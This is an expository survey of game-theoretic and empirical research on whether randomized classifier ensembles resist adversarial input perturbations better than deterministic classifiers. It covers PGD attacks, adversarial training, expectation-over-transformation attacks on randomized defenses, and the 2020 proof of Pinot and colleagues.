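# Whether randomized classifiers can beat deterministic ones against adversarial attack

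## The game between a classifier and an attacker who alters its inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, while a randomized classifier leaves part of the decision to chance. In the simplest version, the defender trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Computer scientists have proposed this as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Since 2020 they have published proofs that randomizing gives better worst-case protection than any deterministic classifier, and other proofs that for some problems it never does. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the proofs assume.

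### Small changes and how to measure them

The alterations can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by moving each pixel value of a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. For each pixel they chose the direction that raised the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Each change has almost no effect alone, but the effects add up over the many pixels in a photograph. They also noted that the same altered input often fools several models that differ in design and training data, which makes switching between models a less promising defense.

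The attacker's changes are meant to be invisible, which is hard to define directly, so researchers instead set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input under a stated norm. The maximum norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may shift every pixel by up to ε. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, give 0.031 as a typical maximum-norm budget for the CIFAR datasets, which are standard collections of small color photographs. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

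### Adversarial risk

Let (x, y) be an input and its correct class, drawn from whatever distribution the inputs come from, and let δ be an alteration. The adversarial risk of a single classifier f is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

The indicator **1**{…} equals 1 when the classifier errs and 0 otherwise. For each input, the maximum is therefore 1 if any alteration within the budget causes an error, and the expectation averages these maxima over inputs. A risk of 0.4 means the attacker can cause an error on 40% of inputs. Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk, so it is 60% in this example.

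A mixture, or randomized ensemble, is a set of classifiers f₁, …, f_M with fixed probabilities α₁, …, α_M, one of which the defender draws afresh to answer each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write its risk as

$$R(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big].$$

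The sum is the probability that the drawn member misclassifies the altered input, and the attacker chooses δ to maximize it. Because the maximum is outside the sum, the attacker must use the same alteration against every member. If the maximum were inside, the attacker could choose a different alteration for each member, and the result would be the weighted average of the members' own risks, which a mixture's risk can never exceed.

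A mixture of two classifiers has a lower risk than the average of its members' risks only if both members are vulnerable at the same inputs but to different alterations. Suppose each member is drawn half the time and the attacker can fool each on half of all inputs. If the same alterations fool both members on the same inputs, the mixture's risk is 0.5, which equals the average. If the attacker can fool one member on one half of the inputs and the other member on the other half, every input has an error probability of one half, and the risk is again 0.5. If both members are vulnerable at the same inputs but to different alterations, the attacker has to choose which member to target, and the risk drops to 0.25.

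### Attacks and training in practice

Nobody can try every alteration of a photograph, so researchers search for a damaging one. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the center of both attack and defense. It starts at a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then takes a step of size η that raises the loss, and if the step has left the permitted region, it goes back to the nearest permitted point. Then it repeats. For the maximum norm one step is

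$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where Π is the return to the permitted region. (The method climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) The loss L is a smooth stand-in for the error count, usually the cross-entropy that also serves in training. The error count itself is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient offers no direction to follow.

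In adversarial training, an attack searches for damaging alterations to each batch of training inputs, and the training algorithm then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the altered inputs. This changes the network, so the attack has to find new alterations for the next batch. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this early on with a one-step attack on images of handwritten digits, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

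Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD-altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a harder dataset with ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network trained only on unaltered pictures. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Accuracy fell because the search for harmful changes improved, since the network and the limit on pixel changes were the same in all three tests.

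Accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy because, as Mądry and colleagues put it, one can never be certain that an attack finds the worst input. This later proved a serious problem for mixtures. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the usual adaptation of PGD, which follows the loss averaged over a mixture's members, can overstate the mixture's robustness.

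### Drawing one member or asking all of them

A defender with several classifiers can use them all instead of picking one at random. A voting ensemble runs every member on each input and combines their outputs, so it is deterministic. With four networks of equal size, the ensemble takes four times as much computation per input as a mixture, which runs only one randomly chosen member.

Randomized and deterministic classifiers also fail differently. Suppose there are two possible classes, three classifiers all label an unaltered photograph correctly, and a randomized mixture draws each classifier with probability 1/3. The attacker's success depends on how many of the three a single alteration can fool.

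| Most members that one alteration fools | Error probability, one member drawn | Error probability, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

If an attack fools only one of the three members, the majority vote is still right, but the mixture is wrong one time in three. If it fools two, the vote is always wrong, while the mixture is right one time in three, when it draws the third member. With equal numbers of these two kinds of input, both defenses have a risk of 1/2. If an attack can fool two members at once on three quarters of the inputs, the mixture's risk is about 0.58 and the vote's is 0.75. Pinot and colleagues point out that a majority vote ignores the minority, while every member of a mixture contributes according to its probability, whatever the others answer. In practice, many voting ensembles add up the members' numerical scores for each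 class instead of counting votes, so one very confident member can outweigh two hesitant ones.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies, a textbook game, is the easiest place to see why chance should help. Two players each place a coin heads or tails up, then reveal their coins at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides agree, and the other wins if they differ. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "heads". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure strategies, such as 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails.

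An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. It is pure if both strategies are deterministic and mixed if they may be random. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because whichever sides the coins show, the loser would have won by turning their own coin over. Its only mixed equilibrium is for both players to toss their coins fairly, so that the matcher wins half the time. One half is the value of the game, because each player can keep the other from winning more often than that.

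Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, apply the game to classifiers. Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, both label an input x correctly. One alteration within the budget fools f₁ and another fools f₂, but none fools both. The attacker plays the matcher and wins by aiming at the classifier the defender uses. A defender who always uses the same classifier is certain to lose, while one who chooses between them with a fair coin loses half the time. A biased coin is worse because the attacker can aim at the more likely classifier. If the defender draws f₁ with probability 0.6, the attacker aims at f₁ every time and succeeds in 60% of cases.

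In this example, if both sides may use only pure strategies, the error probability depends on who commits first. If the defender commits first, the attacker sees the choice and the error probability is 1. If the attacker commits first, the defender answers with the other classifier and the error probability is 0. The duality gap is the difference between these two values, here 1. If both sides may randomize, the value is 1/2 in either order, so the gap is 0.

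The full game has the same structure with larger strategies. The attacker's strategy, A, specifies how to alter every labeled input, possibly at random, and the defender's strategy, μ, is a classifier or a mixture. If r(μ, A) is the resulting expected error, then

$$\max_{A}\min_{\mu} r(\mu,A)\;\le\;\min_{\mu}\max_{A} r(\mu,A).$$

The attacker commits first on the left side of the inequality, and the defender commits first on the right. Mathematical papers write supremum and infimum instead of maximum and minimum, because a best strategy may not exist. The right side is the lowest adversarial risk that the defender can reach. The inequality holds for every game of this kind, since committing first never helps a player. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, use the two sides to characterize equilibrium. If the sides are equal,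 and each player has a strategy that is optimal when committing first, those two strategies form an equilibrium.

### Who moves when

In the adversarial-risk formulas, the defender always commits first, fixing the members and their probabilities. The attacker studies them and chooses an alteration for each input, and then a random draw selects which member answers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the attacker unlimited queries and complete access to the classifier, including its architecture and gradients. The attacker lacks only knowledge of the draw and control over it.

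The protection depends entirely on the attacker not knowing which member will be drawn. If the attacker could predict the draw, for instance because the defender used a guessable random number generator, the attacker would tailor each alteration to the member about to answer. The maximum in the formula would then move inside the sum, and the mixture's risk would rise to the average of its members' risks. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so the defender would do at least as well by always using the member with the lowest risk.

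The attacker moves second, so it does not need to randomize. The error a randomized attack causes is an average over the alterations it might choose, and at least one of those alterations does as well as the average. Adversarial risk also counts only one submission per input, so it understates a mixture's vulnerability if the attacker can resubmit the same altered picture until the mixture draws a classifier that misclassifies it.

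### What a mixture has to beat

A mixture that puts all its probability on one classifier is deterministic, so allowing mixtures never raises the lowest risk the defender can achieve. The dispute is over whether it lowers that risk, and the answer depends on which deterministic classifiers the mixtures are compared with.

The weakest requirement for a mixture is that it have a lower adversarial risk than its best member, R(α) < minᵢ R(fᵢ). The mixture of f₁ and f₂ in the example meets it, since its risk is 1/2 and its best member's is 1.

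Let H be the set of base classifiers from which the defender picks or mixes, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a given architecture. A stricter requirement is that the best mixture of classifiers from H have a lower risk than the best single classifier in H. The success of mixing f₁ and f₂ does not show this, because H may contain a third classifier that is correct everywhere within the budget around x. That classifier would have risk 0, so the defender should use it alone.

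The most demanding test compares the mixture with every deterministic classifier, meaning any function from inputs to classes, even one that nobody could train. The mixture cannot win on a single input, because a function that always returns that input's label is never wrong there. It also cannot win if inputs of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, because their neighborhoods then don't overlap and a deterministic function can label each neighborhood correctly. The mixture can win only if the attacker can move inputs of different classes to the same point, which makes some errors unavoidable for any classifier.

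A mixture that beats every deterministic classifier also beats the best of any set and the best of its own members, but beating its members or a particular set doesn't mean it beats every deterministic classifier. A theorem about all possible functions can therefore be true without settling what happens with the networks a defender can train. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues think this explains much of the apparent conflict between results.

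Pinot and colleagues claim that for any deterministic classifier there is a mixture with a lower worst-case risk against an attacker who is penalized for altering inputs. This wording allows a different mixture for each classifier. But if a best deterministic classifier exists, the mixture that beats it also beats all the others. The number of classes also matters when comparing randomized classifiers with all deterministic functions, and Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that most of the theory has dealt with only two classes.

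## Before 2020: unpredictable classifiers in theory and the first randomized defenses

The idea that an unpredictable classifier is harder to fool predates the proofs about it and comes from research on spam, malware and network intrusion, where attackers keep adapting to the filters they face. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) give the usual reasoning in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attacker who doesn't know exactly which classifier will be used has to change a message more to keep the same expected chance of getting it through.

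### Games between a filter and a spammer

The early games had no randomness. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled a game between the designer of a spam filter, who chooses a classifier, and a spammer, who chooses how to rewrite each spam message. The spammer has no fixed perturbation budget, but each change lowers the spammer's utility, for example by one unit per added word. In the experiments, each spam message that got through earned the spammer 20 units, so a rewrite that lowered utility by more than 20 was not worth making.

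The number of possible classifiers grows so fast with the number of features that computing an equilibrium is generally hopeless. Dalvi and colleagues therefore restricted the game. The filter is naive Bayes, which adds up a score for each word, each side moves once, and both know all the costs. The spammer also assumes that the filter's designer has not prepared for an attack. The spammer's problem is then to find the cheapest set of changes that brings a message's score below the threshold. The designer works backward from that solution. If A(x) is the spammer's rewrite of message x, the probability of receiving x′ as spam becomes

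$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam}),$$

which adds up all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′.

On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and all 481 once the spammer could add words. A filter designed to account for the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. But when Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The spammer added innocent-looking words, the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent, and the spammer dropped them, which made them look innocent again. Players of matching pennies cycle in the same way if each always responds to the other's last move. Dalvi and colleagues did not try a random filter.

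They also assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely, which *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) called unrealistic. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) kept the assumption because a spammer can probe a filter before sending anything. In a Stackelberg game, as in adversarial risk, one player commits first and the other sees the choice before moving. Here the learner commits to the weights of a linear classifier, and the sender then shifts the messages, with a penalty on the squared distance each one moves.

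Such two-level problems are hard to solve even when every part is linear. This one is manageable if the sender can move a message to any point in the space of features and the sender's loss is smooth and convex (so that any local minimum is a global one). Each message then moves along the filter's weight vector by an amount that a single equation determines, and the learner can include that equation in its own training problem. In pairwise tests on four email collections, the best of the resulting filters did significantly better than a support vector machine (a common linear classifier) 69 times and significantly worse 6 times. Against a filter from the simultaneous-move game that Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) analyze in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, it did significantly better 16 times and significantly worse 14 times.

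The convexity condition fails when the sender's loss is the exact opposite of the learner's, as in adversarial risk. Brückner and Scheffer treat that case separately, as a search for the worst change to each message. In every version the learner commits to one set of weights and the sender sees it, so Brückner and Scheffer never consider hiding anything from the sender.

### Mixing two classifiers

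In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) asked how much a defender should randomize. The defender has two classifiers, h₁ and h₂, and chooses only the probability p of using h₁. The attacker observes the decisions and tries to reconstruct the rule behind them. A deterministic classifier offers little protection, because if the defender can learn it efficiently from data, the attacker can learn it efficiently from its decisions. If the defender randomizes, the attacker's best single copy is wrong on a fraction Δ·min(p, 1−p) of inputs, where Δ is the fraction on which h₁ and h₂ disagree.

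For targeted attacks, in which the attacker looks for one input that gets through, the game is solvable because the attacker may aim at only one of the two classifiers. The attack succeeds for certain if the defender draws that classifier, and with probability 1−Δ if the defender draws the other. The defender's error is therefore

$$p+(1-p)(1-\Delta)=1-(1-p)\Delta$$

if the attacker aims at h₁, and 1−pΔ if the attacker aims at h₂. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 1/2, where the error is 1−Δ/2. A defender who always uses the same classifier has an error of 1, so randomizing gains Δ/2. If Δ is 1, this is matching pennies.

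Choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin is best even when one is much more accurate than the other. But two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each is wrong on 2% of messages, they disagree on at most 4%, and a targeted attack on the mixture still succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li conclude that better classifiers do worse under targeted attack, but they warn against taking this as advice to use bad ones. In their experiments on email, randomizing likewise made the attacker's reconstruction less accurate, but this advantage shrank as the training sets grew and the two classifiers became more alike.

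This estimate uses the rate at which the classifiers disagree on ordinary messages as the rate at which an attack on one fails against the other. The two rates can differ. Two image classifiers that agree on nearly every unaltered photograph might still be vulnerable to different alterations, in which case mixing them would gain far more than Δ/2. They might also share almost all their weaknesses, as Goodfellow and colleagues found that separately trained models often do, and then mixing would gain less. The formula also does not cover an attacker who looks for an input that both classifiers get wrong. Vorobeychik and Li note that such an input succeeds with probability 1 whatever the value of p.

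Indiscriminate attacks, which tamper with a broad range of inputs at once, lead to the opposite advice. In the simplest version an attack spoils a share f of inputs regardless of which classifier the defender uses, and the total error is

$$f+(1-f)\big(p\,e_1+(1-p)\,e_2\big),$$

where e₁ and e₂ are the ordinary error rates. The defender can influence only the second term, so the best choice is to use the more accurate classifier every time. In the more complicated versions, too, the defender usually does best without mixing.

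Other researchers found larger benefits in network security, where a detector's threshold sets how suspicious traffic must be to raise an alarm. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý and colleagues (2014) found that choosing the threshold at random forces a rational attacker into less efficient attacks and substantially lowers the detector's expected cost. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) listed the restriction to deterministic decisions as a significant limitation of the existing literature.

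### Random weights against random attacks

Rota Bulò and colleagues extended the simultaneous-move game so that both sides randomize over a continuous range of strategies. The learner chooses the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution and draws the classifier's weights from it. The attacker chooses a similar distribution for each altered input. An equilibrium exists if the permitted means and spreads form a closed, bounded and convex set and each player's expected loss is continuous and quasi-convex (a weaker condition than convexity) in that player's own choices. In tests on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, they report a better trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms than existing secure classifiers achieved, including under attacks that differed from those assumed in the game.

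The convexity that guarantees the equilibrium also weakens the case for randomizing. In their main example the learner's cost is convex in the weights, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average point. Against any fixed attacker, the learner therefore does at least as well with the mean weights as with random weights around them, provided the game allows zero spread. This argument does not apply to matching pennies, where there is no choice halfway between heads and tails, or to adversarial risk, which counts each example as either an error or not.

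Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, computed equilibria of a game between an attacker and a learner with several fixed classifiers, including deep neural networks. They focused on the attacker, who also needs to randomize in this game. Their method finds the best single alteration against a given weighting of the classifiers, reweights the classifiers, and repeats. It builds a random attack from the resulting alterations.

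### Random pruning, resizing and padding

By then the game argument had already led to a defense for neural networks. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) start from the observation that optimal play in a zero-sum game generally requires a mixed strategy. Their defense randomly switches off some of a network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, each time it classifies an input. The method works on an already trained network without further training.

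*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the procedure. For a layer with activations h₁, h₂, …, the network makes r random draws, picking activation j each time with probability

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k|h_k|}.$$

Stochastic activation pruning randomly draws activations r times, with replacement, and sets any it never draws to zero. It divides each remaining activation by 1−(1−p_j)^r, the probability of drawing it at least once, where p_j is its chance of being picked on each draw. This keeps each activation's average value unchanged. With ten draws, an activation with p_j = 0.1 is kept about 65% of the time and is multiplied by about 1.5 when kept. One with p_j = 0.01 is kept about 10% of the time and is multiplied by more than 10.

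Game theory supports this defense less than it seems to. An equilibrium assigns specific probabilities to specific strategies, but the pruning probabilities here come from the sizes of the activations, not from solving the game. The argument also doesn't show that different pruned networks are vulnerable to different alterations.

Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized the input instead. Their defense enlarges a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 331, then pads it to 331 by 331 with blank pixels placed at random around it. There are 12,528 possible patterns of size and position. They found that changing the padding by even a single pixel could weaken an attack, which shows that alterations made for one pattern are fragile. But an attacker who expects such changes can look for an alteration that still works after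 them. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method took second place in the defense track of a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

Other defenses of the time added random noise before each convolutional layer or dropped activations with equal probability, as *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes.

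### Averaging over the randomness

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that had been presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients, which gave the attack no useful direction to follow even though harmful alterations still existed. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The attacker knew the distribution of each defense's random choices but not the values drawn.

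A random defense obscures the gradient because each draw gives a different one. Part of each gradient is common to all draws, and part is peculiar to the draw at hand. An attacker who follows a single gradient mostly tailors the alteration to a version of the network that will probably not be the one that answers. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye had developed with other co-authors in 2017. If t is a random transformation of the input, the attacker raises the expected loss over all t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

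$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(t_i(x),y).$$

At every step the attacker makes k fresh draws and averages their gradients. The part common to all draws stays the same size, while the random part shrinks by a factor of roughly √k. If the random part is three times as large as the common part in a single draw, averaging ten draws makes them about equal.

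Dhillon and colleagues had tested activation pruning only against attacks that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps, summing ten gradients at each, and fixed a numerical fault in which division by numbers close to zero made the gradients explode. Their standard CIFAR-10 network classified 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, and pruning lowers that accuracy slightly. Their attack reduced the pruned network's accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 in the maximum norm and to 0% at 0.031. An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 47% accuracy at the larger budget.

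Xie and colleagues tested resizing and padding on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Under their strongest attack, the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. That attack optimized the alteration against a small set of fixed patterns, which made it too specific to them. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation makes such an attack practical by sampling a few new patterns at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes more computation, for example ten seconds instead of one.

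A third group, Guo and colleagues, also credited randomness, calling the attacker's ignorance of the random draw "particularly crucial". Their defenses included rebuilding a picture after randomly dropping some of its pixels, or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet. An attack that averaged over the random draws and used a smooth substitute for the steps that have no gradient reduced the strongest defense's accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

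Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter test to pruning and resizing, counting an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the same altered picture ten times out of ten. Pruning still had an accuracy below 10% at a budget of 0.031, and resizing had 0.0%. One alteration therefore fooled nearly every version of the network that the defense could draw. A mixture gains nothing over its members in this case, which is unsurprising here because all the versions were variants of one trained network. The result leaves open whether networks trained to have different weaknesses would do better.

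### Attacks built for the defense

Athalye and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a defense has to test it with an adaptive attack, designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. For a randomized defense, that meant attacking the average over its random draws.

They also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
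- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

They cautioned that the signs may miss some cases of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) write in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless came to treat passing the checklist as sufficient proof that a defense does not obfuscate gradients. In their view, the checklist cannot prove this, and defenses based on random noise often still owe their apparent robustness to obfuscation.

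Adaptive PGD applies the same averaging to mixtures. A mixture has a few members with known probabilities, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the average loss exactly, without sampling. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of every member's loss, weights it by the probability of drawing that member, adds the results and takes an ordinary PGD step. For a mixture of two networks, such as the defense that Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020, this takes two gradient computations per step.

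## 2020: a proof that randomizing beats any deterministic classifier, and a defense built on it

The random defenses that failed in 2018 chose among variants of a single network that all shared its weaknesses. In 2020 Pinot and colleagues proposed mixing two classifiers that fail on different alterations. They proved that such a mixture has a better worst-case score than any deterministic classifier. They then trained one on photographs and reported a large gain over adversarial training. However, the proof applies to an attacker who is penalized for each alteration, while the experiments measured accuracy without any such penalty.

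### When alterations are free

The game has two classes, positive and negative. The defender can choose any classifier that outputs the sign of a continuous function. The attacker chooses one function per class, which moves each input of that class by at most ε. Pinot and colleagues measure ε in the Euclidean norm and note that their results also hold for the maximum norm. They assume that inputs of both classes can occur in every region, however small. This rules out classes that lie more than 2ε apart, for which a deterministic classifier can reach zero risk.

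If the attacker isn't penalized for altering inputs, the game can have a pure equilibrium, which Pinot and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Suppose each input is a single number, normally distributed around 1 for the positive class and around −1 for the negative class. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. Without an attacker, the best classifier labels numbers above 0 positive and numbers below 0 negative, and it is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. An attacker who can move each input by up to 0.5 shifts the positive class down by that amount and the negative class up. The curves are now centered on 0.5 and −0.5, so the best boundary is still 0, but the error rises to 30.9%. The attacker can't raise this classifier's error any further, and no other classifier has a lower error against this attack.

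Randomizing doesn't help in this example. Each classifier in a mixture would err on at least 30.9% of the altered inputs, so the mixture's average error would be at least 30.9% too.

Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium pathological, because the attacker alters even inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and inputs too far from the boundary to matter. With a self-driving car, they write, the attacker would have to alter every image that the camera might receive on any trip. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's gains. If R(h, φ) is the error of classifier h under attack φ, the score is

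$$R^{\Omega}(h,\phi)=R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The attacker tries to raise the score and the defender tries to lower it. The penalty Ω(φ) is either the share of inputs the attacker alters or the average distance it moves them. Pinot and colleagues intend the first as a limit on the number of queries an attacker can send. The second is common in attack algorithms that search for the smallest harmful alteration.

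### Why neither side can settle

When the penalty is on the share of inputs altered, each alteration lowers the attacker's score by λ, and turning a right answer into a wrong one raises it by 1. Since λ is below 1, the attacker always gains by causing an error. The attacker's best response is to push every correctly classified input within ε of the boundary across it, and to leave all other inputs alone. When the penalty is on distance, the attacker moves the same inputs, but only to the nearest point on the boundary.

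The defender's best response to a known attack is to give each region the label that is most common there after the attack. In the bell-curve example, the attacker has emptied the strip between 0 and 0.5 of positive inputs, but the original negative inputs remain, so the defender should now label the strip negative. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it. Pinot and colleagues conclude that the penalized game has no pure equilibrium, because no classifier is the best response to the attack it leads to.

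This chase doesn't start when alterations carry no penalty. In equilibrium, the attacker also moves positive inputs from between 0.5 and 1 down into the strip. These moves cause no errors, but they keep positive inputs in the majority there, so the defender has no reason to relabel the strip. With any penalty, the attacker stops making these moves because they would be penalized and gain nothing.

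The argument works only if the classifier has a decision boundary, and Pinot and colleagues don't treat the case where it has none. Suppose positive inputs outnumber negative ones in every region. When there is no attacker, the best classifier then labels everything positive. An attacker can't change any of its answers, so if changing inputs is penalized, the best attack is to do nothing. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium, and no mixture beats that classifier, so the claims about "any" deterministic classifier need this exception.

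Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defense, because once the classifier adapts to one attack, a different attack becomes the best one. They also conclude that an attack meant to work on every classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a given classifier. The absence of an equilibrium is not enough to prove this second claim. An equilibrium can also be missing because one side has no best strategy, only a sequence of ever better ones, and the duality gap can then still be zero.

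### Adding the best response to the mixture

The mixture in their main theorem starts with any deterministic classifier h₁. The defender finds the best attack on h₁ and takes h₂ to be the best response to that attack. For each input, the defender draws h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1−α. With the penalty on the share of altered inputs, Pinot and colleagues prove that the mixture's worst-case score is strictly lower than that of h₁ whenever

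$$\max(\lambda,\,1-\lambda)<\alpha<1.$$

The attacker may choose a new attack against the mixture, so the theorem doesn't depend on the attacker continuing to aim at h₁.

The proof compares the two scores region by region, using an h₂ that differs from h₁ only in the strip on the positive side of the boundary. In the bell-curve example, h₁ classifies inputs above 0 as positive, and h₂ classifies inputs above 0.5 as positive. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, the attacker's best scores per input are as follows.

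| Class and position of the input | Score against h₁ | Score against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0 to 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative, 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Positive, 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, −0.5 to 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

All other inputs have the same score against both. A positive input between 0 and 0.5 is as vulnerable as before, because the attacker can push it below 0, where both members are wrong. h₁ always misclassifies a negative input in the same strip, but the mixture gets it right one time in ten. Moving that input above 0.5, where both members are wrong, would score the attacker 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, less than the 0.9 from leaving it alone.

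The mixture creates a new weakness for positive inputs between 0.5 and 1. The attacker can fool h₂ by moving such an input into the strip, but this gains only 0.1 and incurs a penalty of 0.2. The condition α > 1−λ ensures that the penalty for this attack always exceeds the gain. Negative inputs just below 0 are slightly safer, because pushing them into the strip now fools h₁ but not h₂.

Over the whole population, the score falls from 0.279 against h₁ to 0.266 against the mixture.

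The theorem for the distance penalty works similarly. The defender picks a distance δ between 0 and ε and flips only points at least δ from the previously safe inputs. The weight of h₁ must then exceed both 1−λδ and λ(ε−δ). With λ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, that weight must exceed 0.95, so the defender must draw h₂ less than 5% of the time.

Pinot and colleagues leave the size of the improvement open, noting that it depends on h₁ and the distribution of inputs. But their proof implies a limit for this construction under the penalty on altered inputs. The improvement is 1−α times the share of inputs in the two rows where the score fell. Since 1−α must be below λ, the improvement is smaller than λ times that share. If λ is 0.01, the score can fall by less than one percentage point. If λ is 0, no value of α satisfies the condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

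The paper also illustrates the idea with a drawing of scattered points, eight of which can be successfully attacked. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. With a fair-coin mixture, six of the original attacks succeed only half the time, the other two still always succeed, and three new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. The count involves no penalty, but it compares the mixture with only one retrained classifier, and another boundary might do better than either.

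### What the penalty contributes

A penalty for altering inputs can favor a mixture even when the mixture prevents no errors. Suppose there are 100 inputs and two classifiers, and the attacker can fool one classifier on the first 50 inputs and the other on the last 50. The attacker's score is the number of errors minus 0.2 for each altered input, divided by 100. If the defender picks one classifier in advance and the attacker knows which, the attacker alters only the 50 vulnerable inputs and causes 50 errors, so the score is (50 − 10)/100 = 0.4. If the defender draws a classifier at random for each input, each alteration works half the time. The attacker then alters all 100 inputs and causes 50 errors on average, so the score is (50 − 20)/100 = 0.3.

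The mixture scores better only because the attacker incurs a larger penalty. Half the inputs are misclassified either way, and with no penalty the two scores are equal.

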